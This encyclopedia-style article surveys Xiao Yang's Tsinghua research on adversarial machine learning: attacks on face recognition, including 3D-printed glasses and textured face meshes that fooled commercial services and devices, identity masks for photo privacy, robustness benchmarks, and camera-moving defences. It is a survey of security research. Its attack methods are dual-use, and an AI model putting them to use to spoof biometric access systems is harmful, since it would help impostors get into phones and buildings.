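# Xiao Yang: Career and Research on Adversarial Robustness and AI Safety at Tsinghua University

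## Education, collaborators and career

Xiao Yang (杨啸) is a machine-learning researcher who received a doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing in June 2023 and still listed a Tsinghua affiliation on papers in 2025. Yang studies how machine-learning systems fail under deliberate attack. Yang first worked mainly on face recognition, alongside general methods for measuring and improving robustness, and since 2023 has also worked on models that handle images and text together. Most of the papers were written with a small group of co-authors around Jun Zhu, Yang's doctoral adviser.

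### Basic terms

Nearly all of this work concerns the adversarial example, an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the usual formal version, a classifier f gives an image x its correct label y. The attacker looks for a second image x′ within a small distance ε of x (for instance, no pixel may change by more than ε) for which f(x′) ≠ y. On its project page, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (for Deep Learning)* (Tsinghua University, 2026), Zhu's group describes the added noise as imperceptible to people. That holds for many attacks on digital images but not for an adversarial patch, a visible printed or worn pattern that covers part of a scene and misleads a vision model. The advantage of a patch is that the attacker needs to control only a small area of the picture.

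*Adversarial example generation, defense, and application*, a Chinese survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, sorts attacks into white-box and black-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes to the input will raise the model's error. The survey gives two methods for black-box attacks, where the attacker has no such access. The attacker can send the model many queries and learn from the answers, or build the adversarial example against a different model and rely on transferability, the tendency of an example made against one model to fool another. Transferability matters most for commercial systems, whose owners keep the parameters secret. The defence that recurs most in Yang's papers is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them.

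Yang's later papers involve vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They also involve safety alignment, which is training that makes a model decline harmful requests while staying useful for other requests. An attacker may try to get a harmful answer from such a model, rather than a wrong label as with a classifier.

### Shanghai, Tencent and the doctorate

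Yang's earliest known papers come from Shanghai. In *Recognizing Minimal Facial Sketch by Generating Photorealistic Faces*, a paper for the 2018 ICASSP conference on signal processing, Yang, Su and colleagues proposed a generative network that turns a rough sketch of a face and a set of descriptive attributes into a realistic image. Their poster lists all five authors in the Department of Electronic Engineering at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The same five people published a journal paper on the problem that year, *Recognizing Facial Sketches by Generating Photorealistic Faces Guided by Descriptive Attributes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2018). Shibao Zheng was the senior author on both. The affiliation establishes where Yang worked in 2018, but not which degree, if any, Yang took there. Yang's page at Tsinghua University lists no education before the doctorate.

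According to that page, Yang was a research intern at Tencent AI Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, from June 2018 to April 2019, and worked with Zhifeng Li and Wenhan Luo. Both are co-authors of *Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2019), which came out of this period. Yang and Luo share first authorship, and Yang is listed with both Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tencent affiliations. Face anti-spoofing means telling a live face from a copy, such as a photograph held up to the camera. The team criticized the datasets in earlier work as too small and too uniform to resemble real conditions.

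This work dealt with people who try to deceive a face-recognition system from in front of the camera. It was not yet adversarial research in the sense defined above, because a person holding up a photograph has not calculated anything about the model. Yang's work at Tsinghua returned to the same kind of opponent with stronger tools.

The page does not give the doctorate's starting date or the dissertation's title. By October 2019 Yang was entering contests with Yinpeng Dong, then one of Zhu's doctoral students, and in spring 2021 Yang was a teaching assistant in Zhu's course on statistical machine learning. Yang received the doctorate from the Department of Computer Science and Technology in June 2023. Tsinghua gave the thesis its Outstanding Doctoral Dissertation Award the same month, and Yang also lists two graduation honours, Tsinghua Outstanding Graduates and the Qihang Award. "Adversarial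 Attacks on Face Recognition", a chapter written by Yang and Zhu alone, appeared in the *Handbook of Face Recognition* in 2023.

### Scholarships, contests and organising

In December 2021 Yang received the Zhong Shimo Scholarship, which Yang's page describes as the highest award in the computer science department. Only three students a year receive it across the master's and doctoral programs.

Yang won a smaller but better documented prize the same month, from a scholarship that the department's class of 1984 set up. Huanqiu's news report *清华大学计算机系第三届1984级创新未来奖学金获奖名单揭晓* (2021) lists 杨啸 among the winners. The award, month and subject all match Yang's page, which confirms the Chinese characters of Yang's name. Eleven teams presented projects to a jury of two teachers, four alumni and an investor, who judged them on originality, difficulty of application and prospects for use. Seven teams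 won prizes, and Yang, who entered alone, took one of the four third prizes for a project on adversarially robust face recognition.

Huanqiu also printed a summary of the project, which involved finding out why face-recognition models are vulnerable, making them more robust, and building benchmarks to evaluate them. Its stated purpose was to understand and repair the defects that adversarial examples expose. The summary describes what Yang thought the attacks were for, and was written halfway through the period in which most of them appeared.

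According to the summary, the project had several wins in international security contests. Yang's page at Tsinghua University lists five results between 2019 and 2021, four of them from GeekPwn, a Chinese hacking contest. Two of the event names include CAAD, which stands for Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a common format in security contests.

| Date | Contest | Team | Result |
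|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2019 | GeekPwn CAAD Adversarial Patch | Xiao Yang, Zihao Xiao, Yinpeng Dong | First |
| 24 October 2019 | GeekPwn CAAD CTF | Shuyu Cheng, Dingcheng Yang, Xiao Yang, Yinpeng Dong | First |
| 24 October 2020 | GeekPwn DeepFake | Xiao Yang, Dingcheng Yang, Shilong Liu, Zihao Xiao, Yinpeng Dong | First |
| June 2021 | CVPR 2021 Security AI Challenger: Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet | Xiao Yang, Yichi Zhang, Shilong Liu | Second of 1,599 |
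| 24 October 2021 | GeekPwn, with the project "AI Adversarial Glasses" | Members not listed | Completed every challenge; place on the G-TOP Annual Geek List |

In the June 2021 contest, "unrestricted" means that there is no fixed limit ε on how much the attacker may change each pixel. The October 2021 result is the most relevant to practical security because the targets were commercial face-recognition services. An outsider can send images to such a service but cannot inspect its model, so the glasses had to work as a black-box attack.

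The page also lists Yang as a co-organiser of the workshop "Adversarial Machine Learning and Beyond" at the 2022 AAAI artificial intelligence conference, and of a robustness competition on "data-centric" learning, which improves the training data and leaves the model unchanged. Yang reviewed papers for the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2020 to 2023.

### TSAIL and the main co-authors

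TSAIL, short for Tsinghua Statistical Artificial Intelligence and Learning, is Jun Zhu's research group in the computer science department. Its members work broadly on machine learning, including the generative models that some of Yang's later papers use as defences. Research on attacks and defences is one of the group's ongoing projects, and Tsinghua University says the group pursues it because it provides the "foundations of building robust artificial intelligence systems". This work was well established before Yang finished. *Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Evaluation in Deep Learning* (Dong, 2021), a doctoral thesis under Zhu, already combined attacking models with measuring their robustness, and Yang's publications do both.

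Yang's page at Tsinghua University lists authors for 33 papers, chapters and preprints. Zhu is on 27, Hang Su on 24, Dong on 22 and Tianyu Pang on 13. Yang is first or joint first author of 13. Author lists are weak evidence of who did what because they give an order but no division of labour, though the four colleagues occupy fairly distinct places.

Zhu supervised Yang's doctorate and is usually listed last on Yang's papers, the position that normally goes to the senior researcher in this field. Zhu co-wrote all but a few of the papers, and the exceptions include the two from before Yang's time at Tsinghua.

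Su is usually listed just before Zhu and is not the first author of any of the listed papers, which also suggests a supervising role. Of the four, only Su was already Yang's co-author in Shanghai, so their collaboration began before Yang's doctorate. There is no record of how Yang's move to Tsinghua came about, though Su may have brought Yang there. Yang's tie to Shanghai continued after the move, as Zheng co-wrote a 2024 journal article on the robustness of image classifiers with Yang, Su, Dong and Zhu.

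Dong comes closest to being a regular collaborator. According to Tsinghua University's official profile, *Yinpeng DONG*, Dong completed a doctorate in 2022, was a postdoc in the computer science department until February 2025, and then became an assistant professor in Tsinghua's new College of AI. Dong also interned at Tencent AI Lab, from July to September 2018 according to an older Tsinghua page. Yang was there at the time, but it is unclear whether the two worked together.

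Before the collaboration, Dong specialised in black-box attacks. The best-known result of that work is the Momentum Iterative Method of 2018, which builds an adversarial example in many small steps and carries the direction of earlier steps into later ones, so that the example transfers better to unseen models. Yang was not involved in that paper. Dong is first or joint first author of six of their shared papers, including a 2020 benchmark of image classifiers that Dong's Tsinghua University profile lists as a representative work. The profile also highlights a defence based on diffusion models, the kind of generative model behind many image generators, and MultiTrust, a set of tests for vision-language models. Yang co-authored those too, usually as a middle author. They are better read as the group's work, often led by Dong, than as Yang's own programme.

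Pang completed a doctorate under Zhu in 2022 and then joined Sea AI Lab, the research laboratory of the Singapore internet company Sea. Pang and Yang worked together most closely on adversarial training. Pang is first or joint first author of three papers, published between 2020 and 2022, on training robust models and defining robustness. Yang is joint first author of the earliest, *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*. The two also share first authorship of a 2021 paper on poisoning, an attack that corrupts the data a model learns from. In 2023 Pang was joint first author, and Yang fourth author, of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, one of Yang's first papers on large models. None of the other three colleagues is on that paper.

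Many researchers publish under the name Xiao Yang, so these recurring co-authors are also the best way to tell which papers are by this one.

### After the doctorate

Yang's position since June 2023 is less certain. *MLA-Trust* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, June 2025), a paper on the trustworthiness of AI agents that operate websites and phone apps, lists Yang in Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology and its Institute for AI, at the same address as Dong, Su and Zhu. Yang is joint first author with Jiawei Chen of East China Normal University, who did the work as an intern at Tsinghua. The paper identifies Zhu as a fellow of the engineering society IEEE but gives no title for Yang.

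Someone with this kind of affiliation could be a postdoctoral researcher, a member of staff or a visitor. Dong stayed in the department as a postdoctoral researcher for three years after the doctorate, and Yang may have done the same, but there is no known source for this. Yang's page at Tsinghua University has a footer dated 2023, but its publication list runs to the end of 2024, so Yang or somebody else has updated it since the degree without adding a post. There is no known 2026 paper by this Xiao Yang, and no known later affiliation.

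## Attacks on face recognition

Yang is the first author of the four main papers on this topic. The first tests attacks on digital photos, two more concern printed objects that an attacker wears, and the fourth uses the same technique to protect privacy. Dong, Su and Zhu co-authored all four.

### Matching, dodging and impersonation

A face-recognition model f turns a picture of a face into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training places pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people far apart. To compare pictures x₁ and x₂, a system takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

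similarity(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) · f(x₂) / (‖f(x₁)‖ ‖f(x₂)‖)

A score above a fixed threshold counts as a match. Some of the papers use the squared distance between the vectors instead. When every vector has length 1, this distance equals 2 minus twice the similarity, so both rules give the same decisions. Verification compares two pictures, as when a phone checks its owner's face, while identification searches a gallery of known people for the closest match.

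In a dodging attack, someone alters a picture of themselves so that the system fails to recognise them. In an impersonation attack, they alter it so that the system mistakes them for a particular other person. Suppose the system treats two photos as the same person when their similarity score is above a threshold of 0.30 (all scores here are invented). Two ordinary photos of Lin score 0.75, and photos of Lin and Chen score 0.05. Lin dodges by altering one photo until it scores 0.25 against the other. Chen impersonates Lin by altering a photo of Chen until it scores 0.35 against Lin's.

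### The RobFR benchmark

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 ordinary face recognition models, nine defended ones, and commercial services from Microsoft and Tencent. Three of the defences change or randomise the picture before the model processes it, for instance by JPEG compression. The other six are forms of adversarial training.

The team used four known attacks, including Dong's Momentum Iterative Method, and added one called landmark-guided cutout. Different face models rely on different parts of the face, so an adversarial example made against one model may not alter the parts another model uses. The new attack hides small areas around facial landmarks while computing the alteration. This keeps the alteration from depending on a few prominent areas and makes it more likely to fool other models.

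All 15 ordinary models were at least 98% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photos, but very small changes to the photos could fool them. In white-box dodging attacks with a standard step-by-step method, the median change needed was between 1.06 and 1.78 units per pixel, depending on the model, on a scale of 0 to 255. The most accurate models were not reliably harder to fool. Adversarial training raised this median to about 10 units, but accuracy on unaltered photos fell to between 85% and 91%.

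Yang and colleagues concluded that a model's architecture matters more than its training objective, and that lightweight networks defend worse in every setting. In their dodging tests, however, SphereFace, with 28 million parameters, was fooled by a smaller change (1.06) than MobileNet, with fewer than 4 million (1.22).

They also described impersonation as harder than dodging. That fits their black-box tests on Microsoft's service, where dodging succeeded 76.7% of the time and impersonation 65.0%. With white-box access, impersonation was usually easier, requiring a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 models. The threshold may explain this if it is closer to the usual score for two strangers than to the usual score for two photos of one person, as in the invented example. Tencent's service resisted the attacks better than Microsoft's, but not well enough for the team to call it reliable.

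### From flat patches to 3D faces

RobFR left out adversarial patches because their results depend heavily on position, shape and size, which makes a fair comparison hard. But an attacker in front of a phone or a locked door cannot edit the camera's image and has to wear the alteration. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had shown in 2016 that printed eyeglass frames could mislead face recognition. A person nearby would notice most such objects, so they mainly threaten unattended systems, such as payment machines.

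Flat patches often fail when conditions change because the attacker usually computes the pattern on a flat photo. On a real face, the pattern bends, and it looks different when the wearer turns or the lighting changes. Earlier methods rotated and shifted a flat image to account for this, but that does not reproduce a turning head.

*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with a simulator that reconstructs a 3D face from one photo, attaches the patch and produces pictures of it from many angles and in different light. The team used 200 faces and 37,600 test pictures, with the head turned or tilted by up to 15 degrees. Their attack, Face3DAdv, searches for a pattern that works across these conditions. It also concentrates on the hardest conditions, which added little more than two percentage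 points at best.

In the simulator, the team designed glasses to fool a model called CosFace, varying angle and light together. Impersonation succeeded in 72% of attempts on CosFace, compared with 60% for the best earlier method. On ArcFace, a model the attack had not used, the rate was 31%, compared with 21% for the best earlier method. Modelling the face in 3D therefore helped, but most attempts still failed on ArcFace.

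Five volunteers then wore 3D-printed glasses to impersonate one person. Against CosFace, the glasses succeeded 65% of the time when the wearers tilted their heads up and down, 69% when they turned sideways and 72% when the light changed. Glasses made with an earlier method succeeded 42%, 54% and 58% of the time. The new glasses also passed a commercial check for live faces 86% of the time, against 5% for the older ones. The results support the simulator, but five wearers and one victim are too few to establish a general success rate. These figures come from the preprint. Tsinghua University also lists a 2024 version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* with a partly different team. The glasses may resemble those that Yang took to the GeekPwn contest five months before the preprint, but no known source describes the design used there.

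Face3DAdv changed only the colours on the face and kept its shape. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes the shape as well. Many phones and door systems have depth or infrared cameras, which easily detect a flat print. A 3D-printed piece that covers the eyes and nose looks more like a real face to these cameras.

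Such a piece has more than 35,000 points, and adjusting each one separately tends to produce broken surfaces that fool only the model used to design them. The team instead adjusted 224 numbers that describe identity, expression and skin texture in a statistical model of human faces. This kept the shape close to a plausible face. In digital tests on one commercial service, this method had a success rate of 88.5%, compared with 71% for point-by-point adjustment.

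The physical tests used 50 pairs of attacker and victim. On recognition services from Amazon, Face++ and Tencent, the disguises raised the attackers' average similarity to their victims from 9–24 out of 100 to 75–84. Four commercial anti-spoofing services each accepted 41 to 48 of the 50 disguises. Complete devices were harder to fool, since they had to both recognise the victim and accept the face as live. Of the two phones and two access-control systems tested, one device accepted 23 of 50 disguises, and its anti-spoofing check stopped another ten that had passed recognition. The other three devices accepted six, seven and three disguises out of ten.

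In total, 39 of the 80 attempts succeeded, which was a serious weakness in products that secure phones and buildings. The samples of ten are too small to rank the devices. Manufacturers update their products, so the counts apply to systems from around 2022, not those on sale now.

### The case for publishing

Published attacks can help attackers, and the code for RobFR, the 3D meshes and the protective masks is public. The authors mainly respond that companies need to find such weaknesses before they deploy a system. In RobFR, they call rigorous testing "imperative" for this reason and mention payment and border control as uses of face recognition. In the mesh paper, they add that developers can use the printed faces as extra training data to strengthen their systems.

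Yang and colleagues did not name the makers of the four devices, and they shuffled the labels of the commercial services so that readers cannot match results to companies. This makes it harder for an attacker to choose a target, but it also prevents customers from finding out whether their own phone failed. The team does not mention warning the manufacturers before publication. Their reasons make a strong case for testing but a weaker one for releasing the code publicly, since they could have sent it to the manufacturers privately.

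### Masks that protect photos

The same technique can also protect the person in the picture. *Towards Face Encryption by Generating Adversarial Identity Masks* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) is about people who post photos online but do not want strangers to identify them with face recognition. The paper appeared at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2021, and two of its authors worked at the Chinese company Alibaba.

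TIP-IM adds a faint pattern to the photo that moves its vector away from the owner's and towards that of one of several chosen target faces. Without a target, the altered photo might match an uninvolved person, so the authors suggested that the website supply computer-generated faces or the faces of people who have agreed to be targets. Another term in the calculation keeps the photo looking natural, but giving it more weight weakens the protection.

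The team tested photos of 500 people against a gallery of more than 1,000. The table gives the results for masks made with ArcFace.

| Recognition model | Top match is a chosen target | Top match is not the owner | Owner is absent from the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (white-box) | 97.2% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| MobileFace | 69.8% | 79.4% | 68.8% |
| ResNet50 | 56.0% | 70.4% | 56.8% |
| SphereFace | 13.2% | 85.2% | 76.6% |
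| FaceNet | 32.8% | 73.4% | 63.4% |
| CosFace | 11.4% | 84.0% | 73.8% |

The abstract reports a protection rate above 95%, but this holds only for white-box tests, and a person who posts a photo rarely knows which model a stranger will use. On the other five models, the owner still appeared among the top five matches for 23% to 43% of the photos. The photos also often failed to match a target. On SphereFace, 72% matched somebody who was neither the owner nor a target, which the targets were meant to prevent.

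In a small test, Tencent's face search correctly identified all 20 unprotected photos. With masks, a target came first for six photos and appeared in the top five for 16. The team did not report how often the owner still came first.

The masks are also easier to see than the authors' phrase "visually identical" suggests. The photos masked with ArcFace scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on a common scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical. *Face Encryption via Frequency-Restricted Identity-Agnostic Attacks* (2023) reviews earlier methods, including TIP-IM, and criticises such methods for conspicuous patterns or changes to the person's appearance.

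### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Before a system compares faces, it has to find, crop and resize the face in each photo. TIP-IM's original tests used faces that the team had already cropped in one standard way. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) retested TIP-IM and two other attacks on 3,000 photos with seven face-detection programs. They used the same recognition model throughout, which favours the attacker.

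All three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time when attacker and system used the same face detector. With different detectors, the lowest success rate was 22%, for a protective method called LowKey, while TIP-IM's fell as low as 51%. The detectors crop faces differently, which changes the features the recognition model relies on. The resizing method made little difference. Croft and colleagues partly solved the problem by computing the attack pattern over several crops at once, which in one comparison raised the success rate of LowKey from 66% to 90% and of TIP-IM from 84% to 90%.

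Ordinary handling of a photo may also weaken its protection. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) compressed 100 protected portraits and halved their size. Image-editing and talking-face software then produced results much closer to those from unprotected photos. The researchers did not test face recognition, so this is only indirect evidence about masks like TIP-IM's.

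Some newer methods hold up better under image processing. The method in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) lost only a little protection when its developers blurred the pictures. With *AEGIS* (2025), which protects 3D face avatars, recognition still failed every time after several kinds of filtering and after neural face restoration.

The computation required is another obstacle, because TIP-IM and many later methods make a new mask for each photo. In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues make one mask per person from a single photo and reuse it. With masks made against ArcFace, the top match was wrong for 77% to 97% of photos, depending on the recognition model. This is better protection than TIP-IM gave in 2020, though the tests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. It may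 still not be enough for someone with many photos online, since a single correct match can reveal who they are. A posted photo also keeps its original mask, so anyone who has copied it can try again later with a better model.

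## Measuring and strengthening robustness

Most of the face-recognition tests measured an attack's success rate at one setting. Yang also worked on the broader problems of measuring a model's robustness fairly and increasing it. Dong and Pang led the work on measurement and training, and Yang was listed as second to fourth author on those papers. Yang had a larger role in developing a defence that moves the camera to get a better view, as second author of the first paper and joint first author of its successor.

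### One score or a curve

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested 16 image classifiers against 15 attacks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2020. Eight of the classifiers sort the small pictures of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and the other eight work on ImageNet, a collection of larger photos. Two of the 16 classifiers have no defence, and the 15 attacks include three methods counted twice, once with white-box access and once through a substitute model.

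Earlier papers usually gave a model's accuracy at one value of the limit ε. Dong and colleagues instead drew two curves. The first shows accuracy as ε grows. The second shows accuracy at a fixed ε as the attacker takes more steps or sends more queries, so it distinguishes a model whose accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps from one whose accuracy falls to zero after 100.

The ranking of two defences can change along the first curve because each image has its own breaking point, the smallest change that makes the model wrong. Accuracy at ε is the share of images whose breaking point is above ε. In an invented example with ten images and pixel values from 0 to 1, model A breaks between 0.06 and 0.10 on every image, while model B breaks at 0.02 on six and at 0.20 on the other four. At ε = 0.05, A gets all ten right and B gets four, but at ε = 0.15, A gets none right and B still gets four.

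The benchmark contains a real case of two defenses changing rank as the perturbation limit ε grows. PGD-AT is the standard form of adversarial training, and TRADES is a variant that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack. Under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES was more accurate at ε = 0.05 and PGD-AT at ε = 0.15. Both models were trained for a limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), where TRADES led by 57% to 48% against one common step-by-step attack. The reversal matters little for attacks that have to stay hidden, because 0.15 is almost five times the training limit and changes that large are usually easy to see.

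The choice of attack changed the ranking more. RSE, a defence that adds random noise inside the model, kept only 24% accuracy against the same white-box attack. It kept 80% against NES, a black-box attack that uses repeated queries to estimate which changes will help. This was higher than PGD-AT and TRADES, because RSE's random answers make those estimates unreliable. Another query-based attack, which does not use such estimates, reduced RSE's accuracy to 49%. Overall, the adversarially trained models were the most robust.

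*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by other researchers, had recommended the curves earlier that year. Many teams did not follow the advice. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 robustness papers at three recent conferences, and 12 of them had results for only one limit.

### Adversarial training and its settings

Pang, in *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, credits the usual formula for adversarial training to Madry and colleagues (2018):

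min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

As before, x is an image, y is its correct label, and x′ is the attacker's version, at a distance ‖x′ − x‖ of at most ε from x. D is the distribution the training data come from, and E is the average over that data. The model f has adjustable parameters θ, and the loss L rises as the model's prediction gets worse.

In the inner "max", the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer "min", the developer adjusts θ to lower the average loss on these worst cases. The inner problem usually cannot be solved exactly for a neural network, so PGD-AT approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and brings the image back within the limit after each one.

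By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to PGD-AT. Then new benchmarks showed that stopping its training early gave about the same gain as nearly all of them. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), Pang, Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the ordinary training settings. They found that 21 published methods for CIFAR-10 trained for anywhere from 30 to 300 passes through the data and used three different values of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small.

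The team then trained the same network with each value. The table gives its accuracy on unaltered images, under a ten-step PGD attack, and under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks.

| Weight decay | Unaltered images | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

These models have almost the same ordinary accuracy, but their accuracy under attack differs by as much as seven points, which could easily exceed the benefit of a new defence. A team that compared its method with a baseline trained with a weight decay of 0.0002 might therefore have measured the effect of weight decay rather than its method.

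Pang and colleagues point to three papers with conflicting results on TRADES and PGD-AT. Two used the same weight decay for both methods, and TRADES performed better. The third used 0.0005 for PGD-AT and 0.0002 for TRADES, and PGD-AT performed better. When Pang's team retrained TRADES at the higher value, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose by about four points on a large network and by two to three on a smaller one. These gains put it above the best comparable results on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

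Other settings mattered less. Weakening the attack early in training, as some teams do, raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.5% to 86.5% and barely changed accuracy under PGD. But it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, by about two points, a loss that testing with PGD alone would have missed.

The authors caution that their findings may not carry over from CIFAR-10 to other data. The effect also varied by method, as raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 4.5 points under PGD for PGD-AT but only about one point for two faster kinds of adversarial training. Even so, the result weakens any ranking of methods that relies on models other teams have released. This includes the group's own 2020 benchmark, which tested public models with the settings their developers had chosen.

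### A camera that moves

Pang also noted that progress in adversarial training had slowed since 2018, and suggested turning passive defences into dynamic ones. A passive defence works with whatever image it receives. Examples are adversarial training and purification, which tries to find a patch and erase it. Pang had in mind software that cleans each image as it arrives. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) went further in *Embodied Active Defense* by letting the system choose what to look at next.

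Their system, EAD, has two parts. At step t, the perception model f receives the current view o_t and the belief b_(t−1), a summary of the earlier views. It returns a prediction ŷ_t and an updated belief b_t:

(ŷ_t, b_t) = f(o_t, b_(t−1))

The policy model then uses b_t to choose how far to turn the camera sideways and up or down. The new angle provides the next view, and the cycle repeats for up to four steps in the face tests. A patch that makes Chen look like Lin from the front may work less well from the side, and the perception model can combine the two views.

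EAD's policy aims for the view that most reduces uncertainty in a single step. The authors write this reduction as

H(y | b_(t−1)) − H(y | b_(t−1), o_t)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain. The weakness is that the policy looks only one move ahead. It often returned to angles it had already tried, and some of those were angles from which the patch worked well. Training was also difficult, because it required a simulator that could calculate how a tiny camera movement would change every pixel. Many simulators cannot do this, and neither can a real street.

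### Rewards over several steps

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, tried to fix both problems. Their version, REIN-EAD, takes up to 16 steps in the face tests and aims for a good prediction at the last step, T. The goal is to minimise

L(ŷ_T, y) + λH(ŷ_T)

The first term is the final prediction loss. The second penalises an undecided answer, and λ sets its weight.

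The policy learns by trial and error, so the simulator only has to supply the next view. A reward at the very end would say little about which moves had helped. Yang and colleagues therefore reward each step:

r_t = L(ŷ_(t−1), y) − γL(ŷ_t, y)

The discount γ gives later results less weight. If γ = 1 and the prediction losses are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5, the reward is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 for the first move and 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 for the second. The rewards add up to 1.5, the total fall in loss, because the 1.2 cancels out.

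If the first move had instead raised the loss to 2.3, it would have earned −0.3 and the second move 1.8, for the same total of 1.5. The policy can therefore choose a poor view that leads to a good one. The experiments used γ = 0.95, which changes the total for the first example to about 1.55. The starting loss does not depend on the policy, so a higher total still means a lower final loss. The reward omits the entropy term, which affects only the perception model's training.

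Both systems also need patches to train on. EAD used random coloured noise so that it would not specialise in one attack, but noise rarely resembles an adversarial patch, and covering the possibilities takes many samples. For REIN-EAD, the team computed patches once, before training, by running PGD against the network that extracts image features. This took about 20 minutes on eight graphics processors for about 50,000 training examples, whereas adversarial training repeats such a search throughout. The team calls the prepared patches "adversary-agnostic", but PGD is closely related to several of the attacks used for testing, so the system had some exposure to similar attacks during training.

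### Results by task

Yang and colleagues tested face recognition on 100 pairs of faces, with patches covering 8% of the image. They also tested classifying everyday objects and detecting vehicles. The table gives attack success rates for the first two tasks. "Unseen" refers to the most successful attack not used in training, and "adaptive" to attacks the team designed specifically against the defence.

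| Task | Unseen, no defence | Unseen, REIN-EAD | Adaptive, REIN-EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face impersonation | 89.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Face dodging | 98.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Object classification | 96.2% | 4.3% | 29.0% |

Both papers report a 95% relative reduction in attack success rate, which fits the averages for white-box attacks that the system had not seen. For REIN-EAD, the average success rate fell from 97% to 3% for impersonation, from 99% to 5% for dodging and from 97% to 4% for objects. The reduction was only 71% for the adaptive attack on objects, but REIN-EAD still did better there than any passive defence in the comparison. Against the best of those, 45% of attacks succeeded.

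The team measured vehicle detection by average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and marking their position. In the driving simulator CARLA, patches cut the undefended detector's score from 81 to between 28 and 39. REIN-EAD scored 82 or 83 under all four attacks. One passive defence scored about 75 against three of them but only 41 against a patch that looked like camouflage. In an earlier CARLA test with patches on billboards, EAD's moving camera had recovered only about half of the lost precision.

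Neither version reduced accuracy on unaltered faces, although adversarial training usually does. REIN-EAD scored 89.0%, compared with 88.9% for the undefended model and 90.5% for EAD. Extra views alone may explain EAD's gain, since an ordinary recogniser with random camera movements scored 90.4%.

Random movement also explains much of the 95%. It cut the success rates of three of the four white-box impersonation attacks to between 4% and 8%. The fourth, Yang's own Face3DAdv, allows for changes of angle and still succeeded 77% of the time against random movement, but only 7% against EAD or REIN-EAD. This is the best evidence that learning to combine views helps, but it doesn't show that planning several steps ahead helps further. REIN-EAD's clearest advantage over EAD is against adaptive dodging attacks, whose success rate fell from 22% to 14%.

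Larger patches strengthen these attacks, as a larger ε does against image classifiers. When the patch grew from 8% to 12% of the image, Face3DAdv's success rate at dodging REIN-EAD rose from 14% to 34%.

### Simulation, theory and fixed cameras

The adaptive tests on faces are probably too weak. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who does not, but the main adaptive attack succeeded less often than ordinary Face3DAdv, at 4% versus 7% for impersonation and 8% versus 14% for dodging. Its search apparently missed better patches. The team also tried to attack the whole system at once by calculating through every step. This was feasible for EAD's four steps but needed too much memory for REIN-EAD's 16. On EAD it was weaker than the main adaptive attack, so running it on REIN-EAD might not have changed the result.

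Every test took place in simulation. A generative model reconstructed the faces from single photos, the objects were 3D scans, and the vehicles came from CARLA. REIN-EAD no longer needs a special simulator, which makes training in the real world possible in principle. But the object classifier was trained for 150,000 episodes, and calculating the reward requires the correct answer each time.

The theory adds less support than it first appears to. Yang and colleagues prove that the best multi-step policy reduces uncertainty at least as much as the single-step one. The proof assumes a one-to-one belief update, in which different views always lead to different beliefs and no information is lost. The real network compresses a face image from 37,632 numbers to 512, which almost certainly loses information. Yang and colleagues also cite information loss during belief updates as a reason the single-step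 policy does worse. The result is close to true by definition, since the best multi-step policy is the one that reduces final uncertainty most. The proof does not establish how large the advantage is or whether training will find that policy.

REIN-EAD sometimes fails simply because a patch hides the feature needed to identify an object. For example, it kept classifying a green doll as broccoli when a patch covered the doll's face.

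An active defence also needs a camera that can move. Many door cameras and passport gate cameras are fixed, and an uploaded photo offers only one view. People could turn their heads for a fixed camera, but neither paper tests that. Wu and colleagues say their method may need extra hardware or computing power, and warn that it could weaken privacy tools that rely on adversarial changes. Masks on posted photos, such as TIP-IM, should be safe from this defence because the camera cannot capture a second view.

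### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

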